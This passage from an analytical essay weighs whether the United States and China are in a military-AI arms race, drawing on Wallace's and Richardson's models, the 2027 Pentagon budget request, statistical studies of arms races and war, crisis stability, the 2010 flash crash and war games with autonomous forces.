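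An exploratory finding like this justifies another experiment but does not prove a cause. The researchers acknowledge this, since each move depends on everything both players did before. Every group also played against a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. In the 10 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect a slightly higher payoff than two who always chose Safe, so their recklessness was not a race to the bottom.

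The experiment offers limited evidence about governments. It suggests that people can answer one risky move with another without having any special taste for danger, and this may apply to ministers and generals too. But losing £2 is far less serious than losing a province, and a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the danger in the models falls on both sides. Governments also decide over years, through committees, with test ranges, lawyers and rules on testing. Those institutions might weaken the reflex to match a rival, or strengthen it by giving somebody the job of watching what the rival does. To find out which, researchers would have to study officials making decisions together, with shared losses and with some groups facing no rival.

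### Safety as a cost or as part of performance

In all these models and the experiment, safety slows competitors down. People who know armed forces may object that much of what engineers call safety is part of performance. Commanders want weapons that do what they expect. A missile that explodes on its launcher is useless, and a drone that attacks its own side is worse. A state that neglects this kind of safety therefore falls behind.

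Suppose that, in the worked example, each unit of safety reduces performance by only *c* units instead of one, because some of the safety work also makes the weapon better. Equal rivals then choose a safety level of 2/(*mc*η). In the third row of the table, where the risk was 60 per cent, a *c* of 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 per cent. At a *c* of 0.4, the risk falls to zero. If safety work improves performance overall, rivals will compete to be safer.

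Some cases fit the objection. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The American military had strong reasons to correct the problem, because the harm fell on its own side, everybody could see it, and it made the system less useful to commanders who had to fly aircraft near it.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume in their model that speeding up improves a country's chance of being first. They note that early accidents might instead provoke a public backlash that slows the country down, and that speed and risk may not go together at all, either of which would change the game they model.

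Even so, armed forces do not always protect their own people from harm. The Osprey crash that followed the skipped tests killed Marines. Stafford and colleagues cite a larger example from the Second World War, when the American military changed its aircraft so rapidly that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Accepting those deaths may have been justified in wartime, but it shows that a military can know about a danger, suffer the harm itself and still choose speed.

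The objection is weakest for failures that are rare or that mostly hurt others. Testing will quickly show that a drone misses one target in five, but it will probably not reveal a fault that appears once in ten thousand missions. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault is no more common than that, testers would need about 30,000 trials without seeing it, under conditions that matched real war. Few programmes could run that many trials even without a rival. A weapon that has passed ordinary trials can therefore be reliable enough to win battles and still carry a small chance of starting a crisis each time its owner uses it.

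A state that takes precautions against a shared danger also receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that another year of testing would lower the chance of an accidental war by one percentage point, and that such a war would do 100 units of harm to each of two states. The testing is worth 1 unit to each state, or 2 in total. If the delay does 1.5 units of harm to the state that does the testing, even a careful and well-informed state will skip it, although the two together would gain from it. Abraham and colleagues model a stronger version of this problem, in which either country's haste exposes both to the full danger, so once one has sped up, the other gains no safety by holding back.

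Making a weapon more reliable can also make it less safe. A commander who asks for a reliable weapon usually means one that fires when he needs it, and ensuring that can make it harder to keep the weapon from firing at other times. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, because a broken telephone line might otherwise have stopped them from firing in time. He knew that this made it more likely that somebody would do "something foolish down the chain of command". Locks that keep a warhead from detonating until its crew enters a code involve the same trade-off, since they prevent unauthorised use but may also prevent authorised use. Human control over an autonomous weapon is a similar safeguard, since the weapon may not fire when needed if the enemy jams the link to its operator.

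A cyber weapon that works better for its owner can also do more harm if it is stolen. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England using a stolen tool that the National Security Agency had developed. The tool did so much damage because it worked so well. An agency that tested a cyber agent for years might produce one that never failed its owner but was still disastrous once stolen. Preventing that requires tighter storage, fewer copies and perhaps a decision not to build the most powerful version, all of which an agency in a hurry will see as drawbacks.

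Premise 4 therefore holds to different degrees for different weapons. For air-defence autopilots, and for swarms used on an ordinary battlefield, much of the work that improves safety also improves performance, and a small lead is unlikely to decide a war. Competition may still shorten testing, but it also puts a side that fields poor weapons at a disadvantage. For cyber agents, and for any system that could set off a crisis between nuclear powers, the worst failures are rare, partly harm others and do not show up as poor performance, so a government can cut safety work for years and see only the advantages.

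## What counts as an arms race, and whether military AI is one

Models of a race to the bottom on safety are built on the assumption that the rivals are racing. Journalists and politicians often assume this too, and have talked about an "AI arms race" for about a decade. Scholars use the term more strictly, to mean abnormally fast military growth by two or more states, driven by each other's growth. By this definition, a country that modernises its army at an ordinary pace is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. Neither is a country that arms quickly while its neighbours do nothing.

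### Numbers, quality and money

In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers, in which each side builds more of the weapons it already has, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better kinds. Britain and Germany were in both kinds of race before the First World War. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, was so fast and heavily gunned that it made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany could then start again almost level, and for years afterwards the two navies competed over how many dreadnoughts each had.

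Huntington thought a race in numbers takes more and more money and men. A race in quality doesn't have to, because new weapons replace old ones and most of the effort falls on scientists and engineers. An army that updates its targeting software competes in quality, while one that orders cheap drones competes mostly in numbers. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, wants to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

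Michael Wallace, who studied whether arms races end in war, set out the usual test for an arms race in 1979. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* explains that the test requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more states at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than unrelated domestic forces. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other's. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 per cent, and in about seven at 10 per cent.

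Wallace's 10 per cent threshold is a convention, and other scholars use different thresholds or none. British naval estimates rose from about £32 million in 1908 to about £46 million in 1913, or roughly 7.5 per cent a year. Britain's average naval growth was therefore below the threshold during the well-known Anglo-German naval race.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described how arms could feed on arms. Let *x* and *y* be the military spending of two states. In the simplest version, where both states react in the same way,

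d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left-hand side is the rate at which a state's spending changes. The number *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's spending, and *a* measures how much the cost of its existing spending limits further increases. The last term, *g*, is standing grievance, the ambitions and resentments that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival.

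Spending settles when the rate of change is zero. For two identical states that happens at *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *a* at 0.2 and *g* at 10, the results are:

| Reaction to the rival, *k* | Level at which each state's spending settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 200 |
| 0.19 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 or more | None: spending grows without limit |

Arms-race stability means that the states' reactions to each other settle at some level of arms instead of escalating without limit. Here it requires *k* to be smaller than *a* if the two states are identical. If they differ, the product of their reactions must be smaller than the product of their drags, so a state that reacts weakly can stabilise a race with one that reacts strongly. For example, a state with a *k* of 0.3 would escalate without limit against an identical rival, but not against one with a *k* of 0.1, because the product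 of their reactions would be 0.03 and the product of their drags 0.04.

A stable outcome can still be expensive. At a *k* of 0.15, each state ends up spending four times what it would if neither reacted to the other, and is probably no safer.

Richardson's idea of a runaway also differs from Wallace's idea of a race. Suppose that *k* is 0.15 and each state spends 20. Spending at first grows at a rate of 45 per cent a year, and growth stays above 10 per cent until each state spends about 67. Wallace would call this an arms race, although spending will level off at 200. If *k* is 0.25, spending never levels off, but its growth gradually slows towards 5 per cent a year, which Wallace would call normal. We therefore can't tell from a few years of budgets whether a competition is stable.

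The equations leave out strategy. Richardson said they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Unlike the governments in the assurance game, his states never consider how the rival will respond to them. Only cost limits their budgets, and each state knows exactly what the other spends, which real governments often don't. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went on defence, mainly because it had misjudged Soviet costs. This roughly doubled the estimate of *y*, even though the Soviet Union had no more tanks than before.

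Richardson's best fit came from the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. If his equations are right, the yearly increase in this total should rise in a straight line with the total, and it did almost exactly. The total went from about £199 million to £289 million, while the yearly increase went from under £6 million to about £50 million. But five yearly totals give only four increases, and plenty of other accelerating processes would have fitted them as well.

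Researchers who applied the equations to the Cold War had less success. They often found that a superpower's own budget in the previous year predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did, as one would expect if ministries and manufacturers drove much of the growth. Economists have found better evidence of mutual reaction between India and Pakistan, and weaker evidence for Greece and Turkey. Nobody can estimate *k* for military AI, because that would take many years of figures from both sides. The equations are useful here mainly for showing that mutual reaction alone does not produce a runaway arms race.

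### Scharre's argument from spending

In 2021 Scharre applied Wallace's test to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and interdependent policies, but not the one about spending. He cited an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research service, that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of over $700 billion, though he accepted that such estimates are crude.

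Wallace's test is about growth, though, and the 0.7 per cent is a share of the budget. A programme can double several times and still be a small part of military spending. The share still matters because Wallace counted all military spending, so a small programme can hardly affect the result. When AI takes 0.7 per cent of the budget, doubling it adds only 0.7 percentage points to total growth. To raise total growth from 5 to 10 per cent by itself, American AI spending would have had to increase by about $35 billion in a single year, to eight times its size, which would have seemed absurd in 2021.

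### The American request for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that develops and buys drones and other unmanned systems. The office had received $225.9 million for 2026, so the request was an increase of 24,070 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Even if Congress had approved the full request, total American spending on autonomy would have grown by a far smaller percentage.

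The office's old budget was only a small part of what the United States spent in this field. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, spread throughout the budget (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The 2027 request brings such work together. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that nearly all of the money was for "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training. The 2027 request is a fourfold increase on the $13.4 billion. Officials presenting the budget spoke of "tripling" spending on drones and on defences against them (Pentagon transcript, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*).

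A large part of the money would not buy AI. ExecutiveGov breaks down $53.6 billion of it as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

The item closest to AI is collaborative autonomy, which lets unmanned systems work together. The amount listed for it is smaller than Scharre's figure for all military AI research in 2020. Some of the drones will also carry AI, but the table does not show how much of their price is for AI.

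The office would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, Task & Purpose reports, though it could finish in two if necessary. Spread evenly over five years, that is less than $11 billion a year, below the $13.4 billion requested for 2026. Officials planned to spend more of it in the early years, and Hegseth has called it a one-time investment.

Most of the money for AI itself is elsewhere in the request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, and *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes plans for secure data centres and supercomputers. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives a combined figure of $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks. That is about 4 per cent of the request, compared with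 0.7 per cent in 2020, although the newer figure covers much more than research.

Scharre's argument no longer fits the Pentagon's budget request, which, according to MeriTalk, included $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems. If all of that had been new money, it alone would have raised American military spending by nearly 10 per cent.

### What Congress had decided by December 2026

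All but $1 billion of the drone office's $54.6 billion, and all of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, depended on a separate $350 billion bill. Republicans hoped to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In August, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reported that the three committees that had finished their defence bills had left this money out, and that the drone office had the largest single loss. The budget resolutions in both chambers allowed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, and the Senate put off voting on its version.

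The Senate Appropriations Committee then tried to put some of the money into the ordinary budget. Its bill added $3 billion for the drone office, as MeriTalk reports. With the $1 billion already in the ordinary request, the office would get about $4 billion, which is 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted but about eighteen times what the office received for 2026.

None of these proposals had become law. By 30 November Congress had passed none of its twelve annual spending bills, and a temporary measure was due to expire on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Such measures continue the previous year's funding, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon cannot use them to start new programmes or increase production unless Congress makes an exception. On 2 December President Trump insisted that the request "cannot be cut!", while the reconciliation bill seemed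 to have reached a dead end, Defense Daily reported in *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. A day later senators were preparing another temporary measure, and the two parties still had not agreed on a full-year defence budget, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026).

Wallace's test depends on the whole military budget. McDougal's comparison implies that Congress provided about $1.06 trillion for 2026, including some $150 billion from an earlier reconciliation law. If prices rise by 3 per cent, the possible outcomes for 2027 look like this:

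| Congress approves | Total | Growth over 2026 | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole request | $1.50 trillion | 42% | 38% |
| The ordinary budget request and $60 billion through reconciliation | $1.21 trillion | 14% | 11% |
| The ordinary budget request only | $1.15 trillion | 9% | 5% |

With the ordinary budget alone, American military spending would grow at about the top of Wallace's normal range. Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October Pentagon officials were already working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion.

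The table shows the money Congress makes available, whereas Wallace measured what governments spend, which can happen years later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. American military spending could therefore rise quickly in 2027 even if Congress approves little new money.

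### What China spends

China's announced defence budget grew by between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent every year from 2016 to 2025, and by 7.2 per cent in each of the last three. Chinese consumer prices hardly rose in those three years, so growth after inflation was about the same. This is between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold. It is slower than in the 1990s and 2000s, when the announced budget usually grew by more than 10 per cent a year before inflation and hardly anyone was talking about military AI.

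The size of China's military budget is much less certain than its announced growth. China announced about $250 billion for 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Chinese military spending in 2024 at about $314 billion, and the Pentagon has said that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces. Hindustan Times reports that Trump claimed in December 2026 that the true figure, including subsidies, was over $4 trillion. That would be about a fifth of China's GDP and roughly nine times the Pentagon's highest recent estimate.

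If hidden spending grows at the same rate as the announced budget, the announced growth rate is right even though the total is wrong. But a small change in the ratio between them can make the growth rate wrong too. Suppose real spending is 40 per cent above the announced budget in one year and 50 per cent above it in the next, while the announced budget grows by 7 per cent. Real spending has then grown by almost 15 per cent. Outside estimates of hidden spending are too rough to detect such a change, so China could cross Wallace's threshold without anyone abroad knowing for sure.

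Estimates of Chinese spending on military AI are even less reliable. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put China's defence research on AI in 2018 at between $300 million and $2.7 billion. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), the same centre studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military had published in 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment and systems. The sample did not include secret contracts, and the centre had to extrapolate from the published ones. The figures suggest that Chinese and American military AI spending were not hugely different around 2020. They predate the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't show how fast Chinese spending is growing now.

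### Applying Wallace's test

The United States and China probably meet the condition of comparable strength, as Scharre thought, although the United States spends far more. They also plan their forces with each other in mind. They would have met both conditions ten years ago too, so meeting them now is weak evidence that a race has begun.

As far as anyone can tell, the United States and China are not both increasing their military budgets abnormally fast. China's announced budget has grown steadily at about 7 per cent. The American administration asked for growth far above 10 per cent, but Congress had not approved it by December 2026. If Congress approves most of it, the United States will meet the condition for abnormal growth but China, on its announced figures, will not, so this would not be an arms race until China responded.

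The American increase has several causes. Trump argued for the money by pointing to China, and the Pentagon had created Replicator, the drone programme that this office absorbed, to counter China, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. But much of the request would replace weapons used in the war with Iran. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, explained the interest in cheap drones to DefenseScoop (2026) by pointing to Ukraine. The Senate Appropriations Committee names Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China. Officials also promised more than 800,000 jobs, the sort of domestic motive Wallace wanted to exclude. An American planner could reply that the success of drones in Ukraine is what makes a Chinese drone fleet frightening. The budget papers do not show how much each reason counted.

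By Wallace's definition, the two countries were not in an arms race in December 2026. The answer is less clear for AI and autonomy alone. Planned American spending on them is growing abnormally fast by any reasonable measure, even after correcting for money the Pentagon moved between budget lines. The Chinese figures are too old and too vague for a comparison, so any claim about whether the two countries are racing in military AI relies on a guess about China.

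### Whether the argument needs an arms race

None of the five premises mentions spending. They require a government to fear that falling behind will do it serious harm, and to accept less safety as a result. Frank Kendall said that letting the Israeli tank fire without waiting for a human would take "nothing", so the most dangerous step in an AI programme may not appear in a budget. An army could remove human control from thousands of weapons by changing their software, even in a year when its spending fell.

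Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, has written that the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and Scharre agrees. He points out that countries may be racing to adopt AI throughout their economies without racing in weapons. He prefers to call the military part of the competition a security dilemma, in which rivals can make each other less safe at any level of spending, including the stable levels in Richardson's table.

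Scharre also allows for an arms race in a looser sense, borrowed from biology. Predators and prey evolve in response to each other, each becoming faster or better hidden, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Armies might compete in this way over speed, handing more decisions to machines to react before the enemy does. They could end up with less control over their forces and no better placed to win. Huntington's race in quality is somewhat similar, since both sides' weapons change while the balance between them and their spending may stay much the same.

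A country can also race without building anything it thinks is harmful. Suppose two comparable rivals, each reacting to the other, doubled their military budgets every five years and spent all the extra money on short-range air defences. They would meet Wallace's test and might waste a lot of money, but they would not threaten each other much. Charles Glaser's point that arming can be a state's best choice applies to arms races too.

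Those who switch from "arms race" to "security dilemma" still have to show that governments respond to each other. In Richardson's terms, the argument from competition holds only if *k* is above zero for the weapons in question, though *k* can be well below the level at which spending grows without limit. China's budget has grown steadily through very different American administrations, which is some evidence that its total spending does not respond much to American spending. This is weaker evidence about AI, because a general staff can move money from tanks to drones, or give its software more control over when to fire, without changing the total. To find out whether that is happening, analysts would need to know what each army buys, what it allows its machines to do, and when it made those choices.

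## Whether arms races lead to war, and what AI changes

The argument from competition concludes that governments end up worse off than they would under mutual restraint. How much worse depends largely on whether arming against a rival makes war more likely. An arms race that only wastes money does its participants modest harm, but one that raises the risk of war harms them far more, and harms bystanders too. Since 1979, political scientists have used statistics to debate whether arms races have this effect.

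### Counting disputes and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined which of 99 serious disputes between major powers ended in war. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's arms spending to estimate how fast the spending was growing. He then multiplied the growth rates of the two states in each dispute and treated a high product as a sign of an arms race.

| | Arms race before the dispute | No arms race |
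|---|---|---|
| **War** | 23 | 3 |
| **No war** | 5 | 68 |

Of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with 4 per cent of the other disputes. If races had made no difference, about 7 of the 28 would have ended in war. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war.

Erich Weede objected in 1980 to the way Wallace counted wars. Wallace counted each pair of opposing states separately, so the First World War could count six times, with Germany and Austria-Hungary each fighting Britain, France and Russia. The two world wars supplied most of his cases. These pairs are not independent evidence, because a state often joined a war that its allies were already fighting. For example, one of Wallace's pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when Japan had been at war with the other Allies for more than three years.

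Paul Diehl repeated the test in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He also criticised Wallace's index, which multiplies the two states' rates of spending growth. It gives a score of 100 when both states increase spending by 10 per cent, but also when one increases it by 50 per cent and the other by 2 per cent, although only the first is racing. Of the 13 disputes that Diehl found had followed a build-up on both sides, 3 ended in war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12 per cent). A difference at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

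Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining rival measures of arms races with rival lists of disputes. In one combination, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes (8 per cent). A difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in ten thousand. Sample found a positive connection between arms races and war whichever measure and list she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little.

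War was almost twenty times as common after an arms race in Wallace's figures and about three times as common in Sample's, where three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war. Sample's later *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* extended the finding to disputes between minor states. Her work also suggests that the link between arms races and war weakened among major powers after 1945, probably because of nuclear weapons, so the older cases may be a poor guide to the United States and China.

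### Why these figures cannot settle what causes war

All these studies looked only at disputes that had already begun, but a race might also affect whether a dispute happens at all. Suppose that 100 pairs of states are racing and 100 are not. The states in the racing pairs deter each other so well that they have only 20 disputes, 5 of which end in war. The other pairs have 80 disputes, 8 of which end in war. Disputes between racing states escalate more often (25 per cent against 10 per cent), but the racing pairs fight fewer wars.

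Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this problem in 2005 by first listing pairs of states that historians regarded as rivals, then looking for arms races between them, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. This counts against the old advice that states wanting peace should prepare for war, at least as a general rule.

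A correlation between arms races and war doesn't show that the weapons caused the wars. Governments that expect to fight buy arms first, and long hostility could produce both the arms and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore asked for tests that could show whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious, meaning that something else produced both.

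An invented example shows how strong a spurious connection can be. Suppose that disputes between bitter rivals end in war 40 per cent of the time and other disputes 5 per cent, regardless of arms spending. Of 50 disputes that follow a race, 30 are between bitter rivals. Of 200 that don't follow a race, 20 are. We would then expect 13 wars in the first group (26 per cent) and 17 in the second (8.5 per cent). These are almost exactly Sample's percentages, although arms make no difference in the example.

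In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined rivalry directly and concluded that arms races and wars both cluster among long-standing rivals, and that the connection between the two depends on the rivalry. On this evidence, a race between friendly states gives little cause for alarm. The United States and China are not friendly, so a military build-up on both sides would at least be a bad sign, even if it did not itself make war more likely.

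Charles Glaser asks instead whether a state that raced should have done something else. He argues that racing can be a state's best choice when attack has the advantage, when the state is declining and faces a rising one, or when a new invention wipes out its existing lead. Britain was in that last position after it launched the Dreadnought, so racing could make sense for Britain even though Glaser thinks Germany was wrong to challenge the British navy. In his view, the challenge drove Britain closer to France and Russia and left Germany less safe.

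If racing was the right answer to a real danger, restraint would not have prevented the war and might have hastened it. Statistics on races and wars would look the same whether or not racing was the right answer. An American planner could use Britain's excuse for military AI, since cheap drones may one day make aircraft carriers obsolete, as the Dreadnought did older battleships. That would justify buying drones, but not buying them without proper testing.

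### Crisis stability

Budgets are a poor guide to what happens once two armed states are close to war. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or fast. It differs from arms-race stability, which concerns whether the two states' build-ups level off. Two states can spend modestly for decades and still have weapons that give each a reason to strike first.

Suppose that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 50 if it strikes first, because the enemy still hits back. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, a state that waits loses 100*p* on average, so striking first is better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. If both sides' forces are so well protected that a state would lose 90 by striking first, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. If a first strike could destroy nearly everything the enemy has, so that the attacker would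 lose only 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and each side knows that the other is making the same calculation.

New technology has moved this threshold before. In 1970 the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy 50 silos and have no missiles left. With ten, it could attack all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser when the first of these missiles went into service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

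AI might do something similar by exposing weapons that now survive because they are hard to find. Missile submarines, for example, deter attack because an enemy can't find them. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines is first deployed. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but a government that merely suspected its submarines had become visible would worry about losing them. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

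### Time to decide

President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Several of his advisers first favoured an air strike, which might have killed Soviet troops. He had nearly a week to hear the case against a strike.

Nuclear warnings allow much less time. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. A program that followed its instructions would have reported an attack.

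None of the Cold War's many proxy wars turned into a war between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to direct communication between the two capitals and to leaders having hours to make decisions. Patrons also had a chance to restrain or disown the forces they backed. Automated weapons and faster decisions could remove both that time and that chance. Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that proxy wars will add to the risk of great-power war as AI advances, though they say such judgements concern the direction of the change, not its size.

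Governments might respond to shorter warning times by automating decisions about retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, called the "dead hand", to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. A state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to strike first, but an automated system could also retaliate for an attack that never happened.

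### Competition in speed

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes how letting machines fire without waiting for a person could spread far beyond missile defence. People and machines together would probably make the best decisions, but a machine alone is faster, which worried Robert Work. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. The paper adds that leaders could then find it hard to end a war, because their forces would be acting faster than the leaders could give orders.

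If two opposing armies both cut the time they take to approve a shot from thirty seconds to one, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each loses twenty-nine seconds in which someone might have noticed that the target was an airliner.

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that two autonomous swarms operating close together would have to react almost at once or risk destruction. If one swarm's sensors misread a glint of sun as a rocket's flame, the swarms could start exchanging fire without any human decision. Michael Horowitz argued in 2019 that the fear of losing quickly could push states to field autonomous weapons and to use them early. Neither paper could draw on a real battle between autonomous swarms, so both arguments rest on evidence from older weapons and from how software behaves elsewhere.

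### The flash crash as a comparison

The best-documented case comes from the financial markets. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements whose value followed the stock market), worth about $4.1 billion. According to the American regulators' report that September, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began trading them back and forth with one another. In one fourteen-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

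Those trades raised the volume, which set the selling program's pace. If machines passing the same contracts around doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would try to sell 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000, though no new buyer had arrived. The market's main index of large companies fell by about 9 per cent from the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The exchange where the futures were traded disputed how much blame the selling program deserved, but nobody found that a single faulty machine had caused the crash. Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do, but no owner had tested its program together with all the others.

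Armed forces could produce the same kind of loop. Suppose each side's software answers every ten enemy patrols with twelve of its own, which a cautious officer might think reasonable. Ten patrols become twelve, then about fourteen, and about 62 after ten responses. This takes ten minutes if the software reviews the numbers once a minute, but ten days if people review them once a day, and in that time somebody will probably telephone the other side.

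On the day of the crash, the exchange's system stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices steadied almost immediately. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No comparable authority can order states to halt. A pause would also rarely be neutral, because it would help whichever side was losing at that moment, and a missile strike on a ship cannot be undone. Neither army can test its software against the enemy's beforehand, because neither will hand over a copy.

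The comparison with the 2010 flash crash exaggerates the danger in one respect. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, ships take days to arrive, and a general can ground his own aircraft. These limits give people time to intervene that traders did not have. Cyber agents have few such limits, so the flash crash is a closer precedent for them than for other military systems.

### Was it an order or a fault?

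After an attack, the victim has to decide whether its rival intended it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival wants war. A rival that wanted war would have an 80 per cent chance of attacking, and a peaceful rival's machines would have a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. The chance of a deliberate attack is then 4 per cent (5 per cent × 80 per cent), and the chance of a mistaken one is 1.9 per cent (95 per cent × 2 per cent). If an attack comes, the chance that it was deliberate is 4 ÷ (4 + 1.9), or 68 per cent. If a peaceful rival's machines had a 10 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, that figure would be only 30 per cent.

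Unreliable machines therefore make each incident less alarming, provided everybody knows how unreliable they are. A government that has assured the world that its weapons are dependable will struggle to blame a malfunction. Unreliable machines also produce more incidents and make it easier to pass off a deliberate attack as a mistake. Cyberattacks add another kind of doubt because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, so both sides might expect to win.

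### War games with human players

No two states have yet faced each other in a crisis with largely autonomous forces, so researchers have used war games to study what might happen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a game in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced China and North Korea, with crewed and autonomous systems on both sides. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

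This was a single game, and the same players did not play a matching one with only crewed forces. It shows that the mechanism can occur with people who understand the risks, and it suggests a motive for automation other than speed, but it is not enough to estimate how often either would happen.

### Simulations in which language models command

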